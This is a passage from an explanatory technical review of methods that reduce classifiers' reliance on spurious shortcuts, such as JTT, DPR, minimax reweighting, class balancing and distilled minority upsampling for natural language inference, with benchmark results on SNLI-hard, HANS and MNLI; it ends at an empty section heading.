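More than half of the flagged images are waterbirds on water, which fit the spurious pattern. These are false positives, but upsampling them helps. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the flagged set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.7 percent. When they used the group labels to upsample only the true minority examples, it was 75.9 percent. On CelebA, upsampling only the true minority examples gave 57.2 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for JTT.

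Their explanation is that the classes are unequal in size. Only 23 percent of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, so a detector makes many errors on waterbirds of every sort, and copying those errors raises the rarer class's share to about 64 percent. Part of JTT's effect on these two benchmarks is therefore to correct a shortage of one label, which is unrelated to backgrounds or gender. MultiNLI's three classes are equal in size, so JTT has no such shortage to correct there.

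### Copies, weights and graded sampling

Three common ways to give an example more influence are to repeat it, multiply its loss, or sample it with a higher probability. If all three use the same factor, they update the model in the same direction on average, but they differ in how evenly they spread the example's influence over training. An example with a loss weight of 100 appears once in each pass and contributes one very large gradient, while 100 copies contribute 100 ordinary gradients spread over the pass.

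Upsampling minority examples can work better than giving their losses more weight. Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, compared weighted sampling with weighted losses on coloured digits. When 0.5 percent of the training images were minority examples, weighted sampling reached 97.5 percent accuracy and weighted losses reached 95.0 percent. At 5 percent, the gap was only 0.8 percentage points.

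Sampling also makes graded scores easy to use. JTT upsamples an example that the detector narrowly missed as much as one it got confidently wrong. Kim and colleagues avoid this with committee weights, which are based on how many of several models get an example wrong. Han and colleagues instead use one model's probabilities in disagreement probability based resampling (DPR).

Their objective divides the training data into a majority group and a minority group and minimises the larger of the two average losses:

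$$\min_\theta \max_{b}\; \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i \in G_b}\ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $G_b$ is group $b$, with $n_b$ examples. If the minority group has the higher loss, the objective reduces to the average loss on minority examples. Nobody knows which examples those are, so Han and colleagues replace membership of the group with the probability that the detector's answer differs from the recorded label. They then draw example $i$ with probability

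$$\hat r_i = \frac{1 - p_{\text{bias}}(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_j \bigl(1 - p_{\text{bias}}(y_j \mid x_j)\bigr)}$$

where $p_{\text{bias}}(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the detector gives to the recorded label. Despite the name, this is not label-free disagreement, because the score depends on the label. Suppose a detector gives the pair about the deserted pool a probability of 0.05 for its true label, entailment, and gives an ordinary pair 0.95 for its true label. DPR draws the first pair 19 times as often as the second.

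Unlike JTT, DPR does not guarantee that every example appears at least once, so it behaves like JTT with a very large $k$. In the artificial case, if the scores averaged 0.6 on minority examples and 0.05 on majority examples, 39 percent of the draws would be minority examples.

Han and colleagues support the sampling in three other ways. They train the detector with a *generalised cross-entropy* loss, which multiplies the usual gradient by $p^q$, where $p$ is the probability of the recorded label and $q$ is 0.7. Compared with the ordinary loss, this raises the weight of an example at $p = 0.9$ relative to one at $p = 0.1$ by a factor of 4.7, which pushes the detector towards easy patterns. They start the final model from the detector's parameters, so that the minority group begins with the higher loss. On most of the image sets, they also vary the colours, cropping and rotation of the images,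 so that repeated examples are not identical.

The results are percentages. BFFHQ is a set of face photographs labelled young or old. In the training set, 99.5 percent of the images follow a link between age and gender.

| Test | Ordinary training | JTT | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 0.5% minority | 60.9 | 85.8 | 97.5 |
| BFFHQ, minority examples only | 55.9 | 56.1 | 76.8 |
| CelebA, worst group | 47.7 | 81.5 | 88.9 |
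| CelebA, average | 94.9 | 88.1 | 90.7 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 58.6 | 69.3 | 70.9 |
| CivilComments, average | 92.1 | 91.1 | 82.9 |

On CivilComments, DPR's worst-group accuracy was 1.6 points higher than JTT's, but its average accuracy was 8.2 points lower, which is a poor trade for most uses. DPR's impressive result on BFFHQ is only partly due to its sampling rule. Without the three extra ingredients, DPR scored 54.6 percent there, no better than ordinary training. Starting from the detector raised this to 57.5, and the special loss and the image variations together added the remaining 19 points. *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues, 2024) also uses image variations, adding three altered versions of every flagged image in a batch so that flagged images outnumber the rest by four to one. Text has no equally simple counterpart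 to rotating a photograph, since a small change of wording can change the label.

DPR keeps its sampling probabilities fixed, even though their derivation holds only while the minority group has the higher loss. If training on minority examples succeeds, that group's loss may no longer be higher, and the objective would then require more weight on the majority.

### Weights that change during training

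Minimax training avoids fixed weights altogether. Michalis Korakakis and Andreas Vlachos proposed it for NLI in *Improving the Robustness of NLI Models with Minimax Training* (2023). A *learner* model does the NLI task while an auxiliary network assigns a weight to each example. The learner tries to lower the weighted loss and the auxiliary network tries to raise it:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_i w_\phi(x_i, y_i)\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

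Here $w_\phi$ is the weight that the auxiliary network, with parameters $\phi$, gives to an example. The network does best by giving more weight to regions of the input space where the learner currently has high losses. If the learner relies on word overlap, for instance, the network should raise the weight of pairs where overlap misleads the learner, then lower it once the learner handles them. The method doesn't require stopping a separate detector at the right moment or choosing a fixed number of copies. Korakakis and Vlachos tested it on three datasets and found that it beat other robustness methods on adversarial test sets while keeping accuracy high on ordinary ones.

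Other evidence suggests that changing which examples are upweighted during training can hurt worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues recomputed JTT's flagged set on Waterbirds from the final model's current errors. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6 percent when they updated the set every 50 epochs, but 77.1 percent when they updated it every 10. They also tested a method that always trains on a fixed fraction of examples with the highest current loss. It reached 75.9 percent on Waterbirds and 68.0 percent on MultiNLI, the latter practically the same as ordinary training. The set of high-loss examples kept changing, and at times it included as little as a fifth of the worst group on Waterbirds.

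Those variants weight each example separately, so a mislabelled or odd example can get extra weight for as long as the model gets it wrong. An auxiliary network computes each weight from the input, which should make it harder to upweight isolated examples. This may be why minimax training works better, although the two sets of experiments used different data and do not test this explanation directly.

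### Can a large network undo the weights?

The main objection to all of these methods is that a network able to fit every training example doesn't have to fit some examples worse to fit others better. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with loss weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the effect had almost disappeared. Networks trained with different weights made the same predictions about as often as networks that differed only in their random seed.

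The mathematics of the loss suggests why. With two labels, let the *margin* $m$ be the amount by which the score of the correct label exceeds the score of the other. The usual loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ once $m$ is large. Multiplying it by $k$ gives

$$k\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log k)}$$

so a weight of $k$ acts like a fixed handicap of $\log k$ on the margin. For $k = 100$ the handicap is 4.6. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores. When margins reach the hundreds, a handicap of 4.6 hardly matters. For linear models there is a proof that training ends at the boundary with the widest margin whatever the weights, and copies make no difference either, because they sit at the same point.

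In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths on CelebA and upweighted minority groups so that all groups counted equally. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data, and its worst-group test error was 25.6 percent. The widest networks had no training errors, and their worst-group test error was above 60 percent.

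Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting the examples a network has to memorise. A network that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples, because the feature classifies the rest correctly. If it relies on a noisier core feature instead, it has to memorise every example on which the noise misleads it, which is a fixed fraction of the whole training set. When the minority is small enough, relying on the spurious feature requires less memorisation, and training tends towards the solution that requires the least. Reweighting examples doesn't change how many must be memorised, but removing majority examples does. When they cut every group down to the size of the smallest, a wide network trained on the remaining 3.4 percent of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent.

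Later work narrows the objection but doesn't remove it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained theoretically the fading that Byrd and Lipton observed. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that weights can still affect how well a model generalises when training is finite. Practical training always is, and for text it is often very short. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas people normally fine-tune BERT for three or four.

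In *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), LaBonte, Hill and colleagues balanced the classes in two realistic datasets, CelebA and CivilComments, by upsampling or by weighting the loss, and trained well past the usual stopping point. Worst-group accuracy first rose, then collapsed to about the level of training without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting to the minority group within the rarer class, whose few examples the model sees repeatedly. This also explains the decline on CivilComments that LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported in 2023. With suitable class balancing, however, larger pretrained models generally did better on the worst group, even some that fitted all their training data.

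The usual remedies keep the margins small. Early stopping does this directly, and an L2 penalty, which raises the loss when parameters are large, does it throughout training. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored part of the effect of weighting. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had no such effect, and it doesn't limit the size of the parameters. JTT depends on the same remedies. Liu and colleagues chose strong L2 penalties on Waterbirds and CelebA and trained for at most five epochs on the two text benchmarks. The drawback is that the real strength of the upsampling then depends on the penalty and the stopping time as well as on $k$.

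### Simple balancing and the choice of settings

If much of JTT's gain comes from correcting unequal classes, one could simply balance the classes and skip the detector. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested this. They gave every method 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and selected by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Worst-group test accuracies are in percent:

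| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | no | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Sample classes equally | no | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Sample groups equally | yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Cut groups to equal size | yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
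| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Sampling the classes equally beat JTT by 2.1 points on average and took about half the time per epoch. Ordinary training (first row) scored 79.7 percent on CelebA, against 47.2 in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Idrissi and colleagues searched hyperparameters more widely, and the setting they chose for CelebA has a much stronger L2 penalty. Against this baseline, JTT's average gain shrinks from 16.2 points to 0.6, and nearly all of the remaining gain comes from CivilComments.

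MultiNLI is the exception among the four datasets. Its classes are already equal, so balancing them can't help, and balancing the groups added only a point or two, while group DRO added more than ten. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words are a mild pattern that affects few pairs, so strict balancing discards too much useful data to be worthwhile, while group DRO can adjust its weights more flexibly. The balancing results therefore don't rule out a need for detectors on NLI, but they show that a detector there has to find something other than a rare label.

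All of these scores rely on validation examples with known groups, even for methods that train without group labels. When Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings by average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 62.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 81.1 to 40.6 percent on CelebA. Choosing by average accuracy favours longer training and weaker penalties, and weights stop working under those conditions. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, the same change lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 19.7 points for JTT and 15.6 for ordinary training, after which JTT did worse than ordinary training. A method that trains without group labels can therefore still need them for choosing its settings if it is to be worth using.

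JTT may not need many validation examples labelled for the spurious pattern. On Waterbirds, it kept its accuracy with 119 labelled validation images, though accuracy dropped to 76.0 percent with half that number. But someone still has to know which spurious pattern to label. LaBonte and colleagues tested worst-class accuracy as a substitute for worst-group accuracy, since it needs only the ordinary class labels. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, both metrics led to the same choice of balancing method. They left out MultiNLI because its classes are already balanced, so the result is weak evidence about NLI, where a model can do equally well on all three labels and still fail on the minority examples within each.

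## How does distilled minority upsampling work, and what did it gain and lose?

JTT trains its final model on labels alone. But many users want a small classifier that takes little compute to run, and they get one by distilling a large model or by *pruning* it (removing the weights that matter least). Both kinds of compression tend to preserve ordinary accuracy better than robustness.

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, measured this with models trained on MNLI. BERT scored 84.2 percent on MNLI-matched and 59.8 percent on HANS, a test set where the word-overlap shortcut fails. MiniLM, a distilled version with 66 million parameters instead of 109 million, scored 83.1 percent on MNLI-matched and 51.4 percent on HANS, barely above chance. Its smaller size probably explains most of the drop on HANS,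 since a network of the same size trained without distillation scored 52.2 percent. Pruned BERT was less accurate on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong than on the others, by 16.1 points with 40 percent of its weights removed and by 22.7 points with 85 percent removed.

One remedy they tried adapts JTT to a teacher and a student. BERT, the teacher, acts as the detector, and the smaller model gives double weight to the training examples that BERT misclassifies. Du and colleagues used this only as a baseline. Their own method changes the teacher's predictions instead. They prune BERT to five different degrees and compute the variance of the five losses on each training example. Low variance marks an example as easy. If the teacher gives label $c$ the probability $q_c$, the student's target becomes

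$$s_c = \frac{q_c^{\,d}}{\sum_k q_k^{\,d}}$$

where $d$ runs from 0.5 for the easiest MNLI examples to 1 for the hardest. At $d = 0.5$, teacher probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 become 0.76, 0.13 and 0.11, so the student learns to be less sure of pairs that a shortcut may solve. One weakness is that an example on which all five pruned models are equally wrong also has low variance and counts as easy.

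| Training of MiniLM | MNLI-matched | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| labels only | 83.1 | 51.4 |
| distillation from BERT | 83.1 | 53.7 |
| double weight on BERT's errors | 82.8 | 55.7 |
| distillation with softened easy examples | 83.7 | 57.8 |

Upweighting the teacher's errors beat plain distillation by two points on HANS here, but by only 0.1 points when the small model was a pruned BERT. It also has a built-in drawback, because the small model learns from the labels rather than from the teacher's soft predictions. Stacey and Rei set out to combine upweighting with distillation.

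### The steps of the method

Their method, *distilled minority upsampling* (DMU), has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the teacher and the student on the labelled training set, with two passes through the data.
2. Run the fine-tuned student over the training set and flag every example it gets wrong. In the ensemble version, seven more models with the student's architecture do the same, and an example is flagged if any of the eight is wrong.
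3. Continue training the student, now on the teacher's probabilities, with each flagged example repeated six times.

Stacey and Rei believed they were the first to use an ensemble to find minority examples, but Kim and colleagues had done so for images in 2022. Stacey and Rei do seem to be the first to use one in distillation.

If we write the six copies as a weight $w_n$, which is 6 for a flagged example and 1 for any other, the loss in the third step is

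$$L = \sum_{n} w_n \sum_{c}\left(p_{n,c} - \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} q_{i,n,c}\right)^{2}$$

where $p_{n,c}$ is the probability that the student gives to label $c$ on example $n$, $q_{i,n,c}$ is the probability from teacher $i$, and $E$ is the number of teachers. With one teacher, the inner sum is just that teacher's probability.

A labelled example enters this loss only if the teacher's answer is correct or the teacher gives the correct label a higher probability than the student does. Suppose the student gives entailment, the correct label for the deserted-pool pair, a probability of 0.10. If the teacher gives entailment 0.85, its answer is correct and the example stays. If the teacher gives entailment 0.30 and contradiction 0.60, its answer is wrong, but the student can still learn from it, so the example stays until the student passes 0.30. If the teacher gives entailment only 0.05, the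 example and all its copies drop out. The flagged examples that remain are therefore ones that the student got wrong and the teacher predicts better.

The rule also offers some protection against wrong labels. If the pair about the pets on the couch is mislabelled as entailment, a good teacher will still predict "contradiction" with high confidence. The example then either drops out or trains the student towards the teacher's correct prediction. The protection fails if the teacher has memorised the wrong label.

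Distillation also weakens the objection that a network can undo the weights by scaling up all its scores. With a target of 0.85, the loss rises again once the student's prediction goes past 0.85. The weights would still make no difference to a student that could match every target exactly, because its error would be zero at any weight. A very small student cannot match them all, so the weights should determine which examples it fits best.

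Stacey and Rei did not need validation examples with known groups to choose their settings. They took the upsampling factor of six from Liu and colleagues' work on MultiNLI, and generally stopped distillation when accuracy on ordinary validation data had not improved for five passes. Liu and colleagues had chosen the factor of six by worst-group accuracy, so the method relies on group labels, but only indirectly.

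### Results on SNLI-hard

The main experiments used SNLI as training data and distilled BERT (110 million parameters) into TinyBERT (4.4 million). The distillation results in the table are averages over ten random seeds. The last column shows accuracy on the 67 percent of test pairs outside SNLI-hard, calculated from the first two columns.

| Training | SNLI test | SNLI-hard | Rest of SNLI test |
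|---|---|---|---|
| BERT teacher | 90.59 | 80.31 | 95.7 |
| TinyBERT, labels only | 78.25 | 56.98 | 88.7 |
| TinyBERT, JTT with the teacher's errors | 76.25 | 55.93 | 86.3 |
| plain distillation | 80.34 | 60.02 | 90.3 |
| DMU, one student as detector | 80.25 | 65.94 | 87.3 |
| DMU, eight models as detector | 80.88 | 66.42 | 88.0 |
| DMU, eight detectors and eight averaged teachers | 81.01 | 66.48 | 88.2 |

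DMU with a single student as detector gained 5.92 points on SNLI-hard over plain distillation, while accuracy on the whole test set fell by only 0.09 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the student gained about six points on the hard third of the test set but lost about three on the rest. Such a loss is usual when a model relies less on shortcuts.

JTT did worse than ordinary training on both measures. Unlike DMU, it uses the teacher as the detector and trains on labels instead of soft predictions, so this comparison cannot show which difference matters more.

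The ensemble contributes little. Going from one detector to eight added 0.48 points on SNLI-hard, and averaging eight teachers added another 0.06, on top of a gain of six points. SNLI-hard has roughly 3,300 pairs, so 0.48 points is about 16 pairs. Stacey and Rei tested whether each version differs significantly from plain distillation, but they don't report a significance test comparing one detector with eight.

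The ensemble's small gain is not specific to minority examples either. By the calculation above, using eight detectors raised accuracy on the rest of the test set by 0.7 points, slightly more than on SNLI-hard. One possible reason is that the any-error rule also flags many majority examples, and extra copies of them help the student on the easier part of the test.

Rough arithmetic suggests that a single detector works so well here because hard pairs make up a third of the data, so even a crude detector can shift the balance. After fine-tuning on labels, TinyBERT gets 43 percent of SNLI-hard wrong and 11 percent of the other test pairs. If its errors on the training set follow the same pattern, it flags about 120,000 of the 550,152 pairs, and nearly two thirds of those are hard in the SNLI-hard sense. Including six copies of each flagged pair would raise the share of hard pairs from 33 to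 about 50 percent. By contrast, the group that JTT had to find in MultiNLI made up only 1 percent of the data.

SNLI-hard may also overstate the benefit of DMU, because it consists of examples that a model got wrong, and DMU upweights examples of that kind. The hypothesis-only classifier chose the wrong label for every pair in SNLI-hard, so a model that merely avoided that label and guessed between the other two would score 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing among all three. Gururangan and colleagues warn of a related problem. Once the contradictions with *no* are removed, most of the remaining hypotheses with *no* are neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a clue in the opposite direction. A student that had overcorrected, and treated negation as a sign against contradiction, would gain on SNLI-hard and lose on the rest of the test set. The results show that pattern, but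 a student that only relied less on negation would produce it too.

### Results on HANS

HANS is a useful check on this because the shortcut gives the right answer on exactly half of its pairs, so a model that reversed the shortcut would score no better than one that followed it. For this test, Stacey and Rei trained on MNLI and distilled RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT with 355 million parameters, into DistilRoBERTa, which has 83 million. They expected accuracy on MNLI to fall as accuracy on HANS rose, so they let distillation run for its full length.

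| Model or training | Extra training pairs | MNLI-matched | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large teacher | none | 89.6 | 76.6 |
| DistilRoBERTa, labels only | none | 83.8 | 59.9 |
| plain distillation | none | 84.1 | 61.8 |
| DMU, ensembles of detectors and teachers | none | 84.2 | 65.9 |
| generated word-overlap pairs, ensemble of teachers | about 5,000 | 84.3 | 65.1 |
| earlier method with altered training examples | about 393,000 | 87.2 | 68.6 |

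DMU gained 4.1 points on HANS over plain distillation and lost nothing on MNLI-matched. If accuracy on the entailed half of HANS stayed the same, accuracy on the non-entailed half must have risen by about 8 points. The student still scores far below its teacher. But the HANS gain is better evidence of a real change than the SNLI-hard result, because HANS differs so much from the training data and nobody selected its pairs based on a model's errors.

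The comparison does not show what the ensemble contributed, because the DMU row uses ensembles for both detection and teaching, and no row uses a single detector. Du and colleagues also gained 4.1 points over plain distillation on HANS with their softened predictions, although they used other models and their student started from a lower score. Stacey and Rei compared DMU with a simpler version that softens every prediction equally, which scored 60.07 on SNLI-hard, practically the same as plain distillation. They did not test the version that softens easy examples most.

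The generated pairs in the table target the overlap shortcut directly. A language model writes a short sentence containing a given conjunction, then rearranges the other words into a second sentence. It also checks that both sentences make sense and differ in meaning. The 4,695 pairs have no labels, and the student learns from the teachers' predictions on them. Using these pairs worked about as well as DMU, which needs no knowledge of the shortcut.

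Neither test set contains examples that people wrote to fool a trained model. Stacey and Rei did not use ANLI, which has such examples, and they caution that results on single sentences may not hold for ANLI's longer texts.

### Losses on new domains

DMU made the small student less accurate on text from new genres. For models trained on SNLI, the table gives accuracy after plain distillation and after DMU with one student as the detector. DeBERTa, which has 184 million parameters, is a stronger model than BERT.

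| Teacher and student | SNLI-hard | MNLI-matched | MNLI-mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT to TinyBERT | 60.02 → 65.94 | 55.82 → 54.08 | 57.69 → 55.86 |
| DeBERTa to TinyBERT | 59.85 → 65.39 | 55.90 → 53.00 | 57.67 → 54.45 |
| DeBERTa to BERT | 81.26 → 81.62 | 75.61 → 75.55 | 75.21 → 75.05 |

With a BERT teacher, DMU lowered TinyBERT's score by 1.74 points on MNLI-matched and 1.83 on MNLI-mismatched. Plain distillation had improved the scores by 1.58 and 2.19 points over training on labels, so DMU cancelled nearly all of that gain on new genres. The ensemble detector has no MNLI results in this setting, so it is unknown whether eight models would make the drop smaller or larger.

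The losses were greater with a DeBERTa teacher, at about three points on each MNLI set and 0.83 points on the ordinary SNLI test. Part of this may come from longer training. DMU did not improve validation accuracy in this setting, so Stacey and Rei turned early stopping off. With plain distillation, TinyBERT did about as well with BERT as its teacher as with DeBERTa, the better model, which suggests that the student's size limited its performance.

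A BERT student had neither TinyBERT's large gain nor its large loss. Its SNLI-hard score rose by only 0.36 points, and the small changes on MNLI were not statistically significant. BERT had less room to improve, since it started 3.4 points behind its teacher on SNLI-hard, while TinyBERT started 20 points behind. But BERT also closed only about a tenth of its gap, while TinyBERT closed nearly three tenths. BERT makes fewer errors than TinyBERT, so it flags fewer examples, and probably a larger share of those have wrong or doubtful labels. It can also fit both flagged and unflagged examples better, so upsampling the flagged ones has less effect.

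The large gain on SNLI-hard was therefore seen in only one very small student. The HANS result suggests that bigger students can benefit when they still rely heavily on a shortcut, but that experiment used a different training set and a different version of the method.

### Why fewer shortcuts need not help on new text

Some shortcuts learned from captions also work on other text. MNLI shares SNLI's negation shortcut, so a model that relies less on *no* and *nothing* will lose accuracy there. Other shortcuts hardly apply outside captions. Gururangan and colleagues found that *outdoors* is a sign of entailment in SNLI and *cat* a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. A model gains little on government reports by no longer relying on the word *cat*. It needs experience with the reports' vocabulary and longer sentences, which six copies of a difficult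 caption do not provide.

Earlier methods for removing shortcuts had the same trouble. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tried two ways of making a model pay attention to the premise. One trains a classifier to guess the label from the model's internal representation of the hypothesis, and changes that representation so that the classifier fails. The other pairs hypotheses with random premises and penalises the model if it can still find the label. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, instead train a hypothesis-only model alongside the main one and reduce the main model's loss on examples that the hypothesis alone gives away. Their *debiased focal loss* multiplies the usual loss by

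$$\bigl(1 - p_{\text{hyp}}(y \mid x)\bigr)^{2}$$

where $p_{\text{hyp}}$ is the probability that the hypothesis-only model gives to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the example keeps 1 percent of its weight, and at 0.2 it keeps 64 percent. Their other method, *product of experts*, multiplies the two models' probabilities during training, so that the main model has little left to learn where the hypothesis-only model is already right.

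All four methods use SNLI as training data. The table gives the change from ordinary training, in percentage points. Stacey and Rei collected the MNLI figures, which are averages over the matched and mismatched sets.

| Method | Model | SNLI-hard | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| classifier that must fail (Belinkov and colleagues) | LSTM | −1.8 | +1.5 |
| random premises (Belinkov and colleagues) | LSTM | −12.4 | −3.0 |
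| product of experts (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | BERT | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| debiased focal loss (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | BERT | +2.5 | −0.4 |

None of these methods gained on both tests. Belinkov and colleagues chose the settings for the one method that improved MNLI using half of the MNLI validation data and tested it on the other half, which helped it. The two methods that improved SNLI-hard did slightly worse on MNLI, as DMU does. They also gained more on SNLI-hard than DMU did with a BERT student, although DMU started from a distilled model that was 0.95 points better than an ordinarily trained one. These two methods have an advantage on SNLI-hard because they downweight the kind of example it leaves out.

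Results across a wider range of datasets are less bleak than those on MNLI alone. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report better transfer to other NLI datasets, and at least one of Belinkov and colleagues' methods beat their baseline on 9 of 12 datasets. The methods helped most on datasets that had different shortcuts from SNLI or no noticeable ones. MNLI is an unfavourable case because its shortcuts are so similar to SNLI's.

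### One shortcut in place of another

A model that gives up one shortcut may also turn to a different one. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) tested this with six artificial tasks, each with two planted spurious features. In one task the model has to recognise synonyms, as in "What the group hate most is the sickness" and the same sentence with "illness". The first planted feature is a word that replaces "hate". "Like" signals entailment, and "love" signals the opposite. The second is an opening phrase, "What we think" or "What we believe", which is the same in both sentences of an entailed pair and differs in other pairs.

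They then trained BERT to avoid only the first feature, as if the second were unknown. One of their methods weights each example in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct label by a model that relies on the first feature. The table shows how often BERT's predictions agreed with each feature before and after this reweighting. A feature with no influence would score about 0.5. The last column shows percent accuracy on data with neither feature.

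| Task | Targeted feature | Hidden feature | Accuracy without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| find the greater number | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 94.5 → 94.0 |
| compare sums | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.90 | 83.0 → 80.1 |
| divisibility of sums | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 1.00 | 49.9 → 49.9 |
| synonyms and antonyms | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6 → 67.1 |
| logical "and" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.49 | 0.64 → 0.90 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
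| pronouns that need common sense | 0.92 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2 → 51.1 |

In every case, reweighting removed the targeted feature's influence and increased the hidden feature's. Task accuracy hardly improved in any of them. On the two tasks that BERT could not learn, its accuracy stayed at chance and its predictions followed the hidden feature almost perfectly. A test set built around the targeted feature would still have shown a clear gain in robustness. Even when Ravichander and colleagues planted only the targeted feature, removing its influence did not teach BERT either task.

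Product of experts had the same side effect on all six tasks. A third method, *confidence regularisation*, raised the hidden feature's influence on three tasks and lowered it on the other three. It uses distillation and gives softer targets to examples that contain the known feature, so the side effect may be weaker when a student model learns from soft predictions.

Unlike these methods, DMU targets no particular feature. A student's errors come from all the shortcuts it relies on, and copies that counter several of them at once should leave it fewer shortcuts to use instead. But if most of the errors come from one strong shortcut, the copies mainly counter that one, and any other shortcut that predicts their labels becomes more useful. Ravichander and colleagues did not test DMU, and real data contain many more than two spurious features, so their experiments show only that a model can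 switch from one shortcut to another. Such a switch may have contributed to the losses on MNLI.

Reducing social biases in language models can have a similar side effect. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), attempts to reduce racial bias lowered a score that combines language ability with freedom from stereotypes. The score fell by an average of 1.70 points on race and 3.20 points on professions.

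### Adding text from the target domains

If the student lacks experience with other kinds of text, a direct remedy is to train it on some, which Stacey and Rei do with a method they call *domain-targeted augmentation*. They asked GPT-3, an early large language model, for extracts from popular magazines, travel guides, fiction and government websites. These are four of the five genres in MNLI-matched, and the prompts described them without giving any examples from MNLI. For each extract, GPT-3 then wrote hypotheses meant to be entailed, neutral or contradictory, with a few SNLI pairs as a guide. This produced 47,955 pairs, less than a tenth of the number in SNLI's training set. Generating text for all the experiments cost about 100 dollars.

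The intended labels were unreliable. When TinyBERT trained on them, its accuracy on MNLI-matched fell from 54.24 to 45.55 percent. So Stacey and Rei threw the labels away and had the student match the teacher's probabilities on the new pairs, alongside the ordinary SNLI data. With BERT as teacher and TinyBERT as student, the results were:

| Training | SNLI-hard | MNLI-matched | MNLI-mismatched |
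|---|---|---|---|
| plain distillation | 60.02 | 55.82 | 57.69 |
| DMU | 65.94 | 54.08 | 55.86 |
| generated text | 60.26 | 57.17 | 59.94 |
| generated text and DMU | 66.04 | 56.54 | 59.01 |

Generated text and DMU address different weaknesses, so their benefits largely add up. Generated text alone barely helps on SNLI-hard. Combining it with DMU keeps DMU's full gain there and puts the student 0.72 and 1.32 points above plain distillation on the two MNLI sets. DMU still lowers both MNLI scores, but only by 0.63 and 0.93 points when generated text is used, compared with 1.74 and 1.83 without it.

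Generated text helped more on MNLI-mismatched than on MNLI-matched, even though GPT-3 wrote nothing in the five mismatched genres. The student may therefore benefit mainly from training on text other than captions, and the exact choice of genres may matter less. MNLI-matched also includes telephone conversations, which GPT-3 did not imitate either, and these may have lowered its average.

For a larger student, nearly all the improvement comes from the generated text, and DMU adds little. With DeBERTa as the teacher and BERT as the student, the generated text raised accuracy from 75.61 to 77.41 percent on MNLI-matched and from 75.21 to 77.05 percent on MNLI-mismatched. Adding DMU left MNLI-matched accuracy unchanged, lowered MNLI-mismatched accuracy to 76.72 percent, and raised SNLI-hard accuracy from 81.42 to 81.64 percent.

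## Why can strong teachers be poor detectors?

DMU uses the small student to find the examples that the student will later see six times. Du and colleagues had used the teacher, which is the stronger model. Stacey and Rei tried both detectors, with a BERT teacher and a TinyBERT student. The last column covers the test pairs outside SNLI-hard and is again calculated from the other two.

| Detector | SNLI-hard | SNLI test | Rest of SNLI test |
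|---|---|---|---|
| none (plain distillation) | 60.02 | 80.34 | 90.3 |
| one teacher | 60.88 | 80.80 | 90.6 |
| eight teachers | 61.15 | 80.78 | 90.4 |
| eight teachers, also averaged as the target | 61.64 | 80.98 | 90.5 |
| one student | 65.94 | 80.25 | 87.3 |
| eight students | 66.42 | 80.88 | 88.0 |

Replacing the teacher with the student as detector adds 5.06 points on SNLI-hard. Going from one detector to eight adds 0.27 points with teachers and 0.48 with students, so changing the kind of detector has more than ten times the effect of adding more. On the easier pairs, the model loses about three points with a student detector and nothing with a teacher detector. The teacher detector's effect looks more like a small general improvement than a move away from shortcuts.

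### What a strong model still gets wrong

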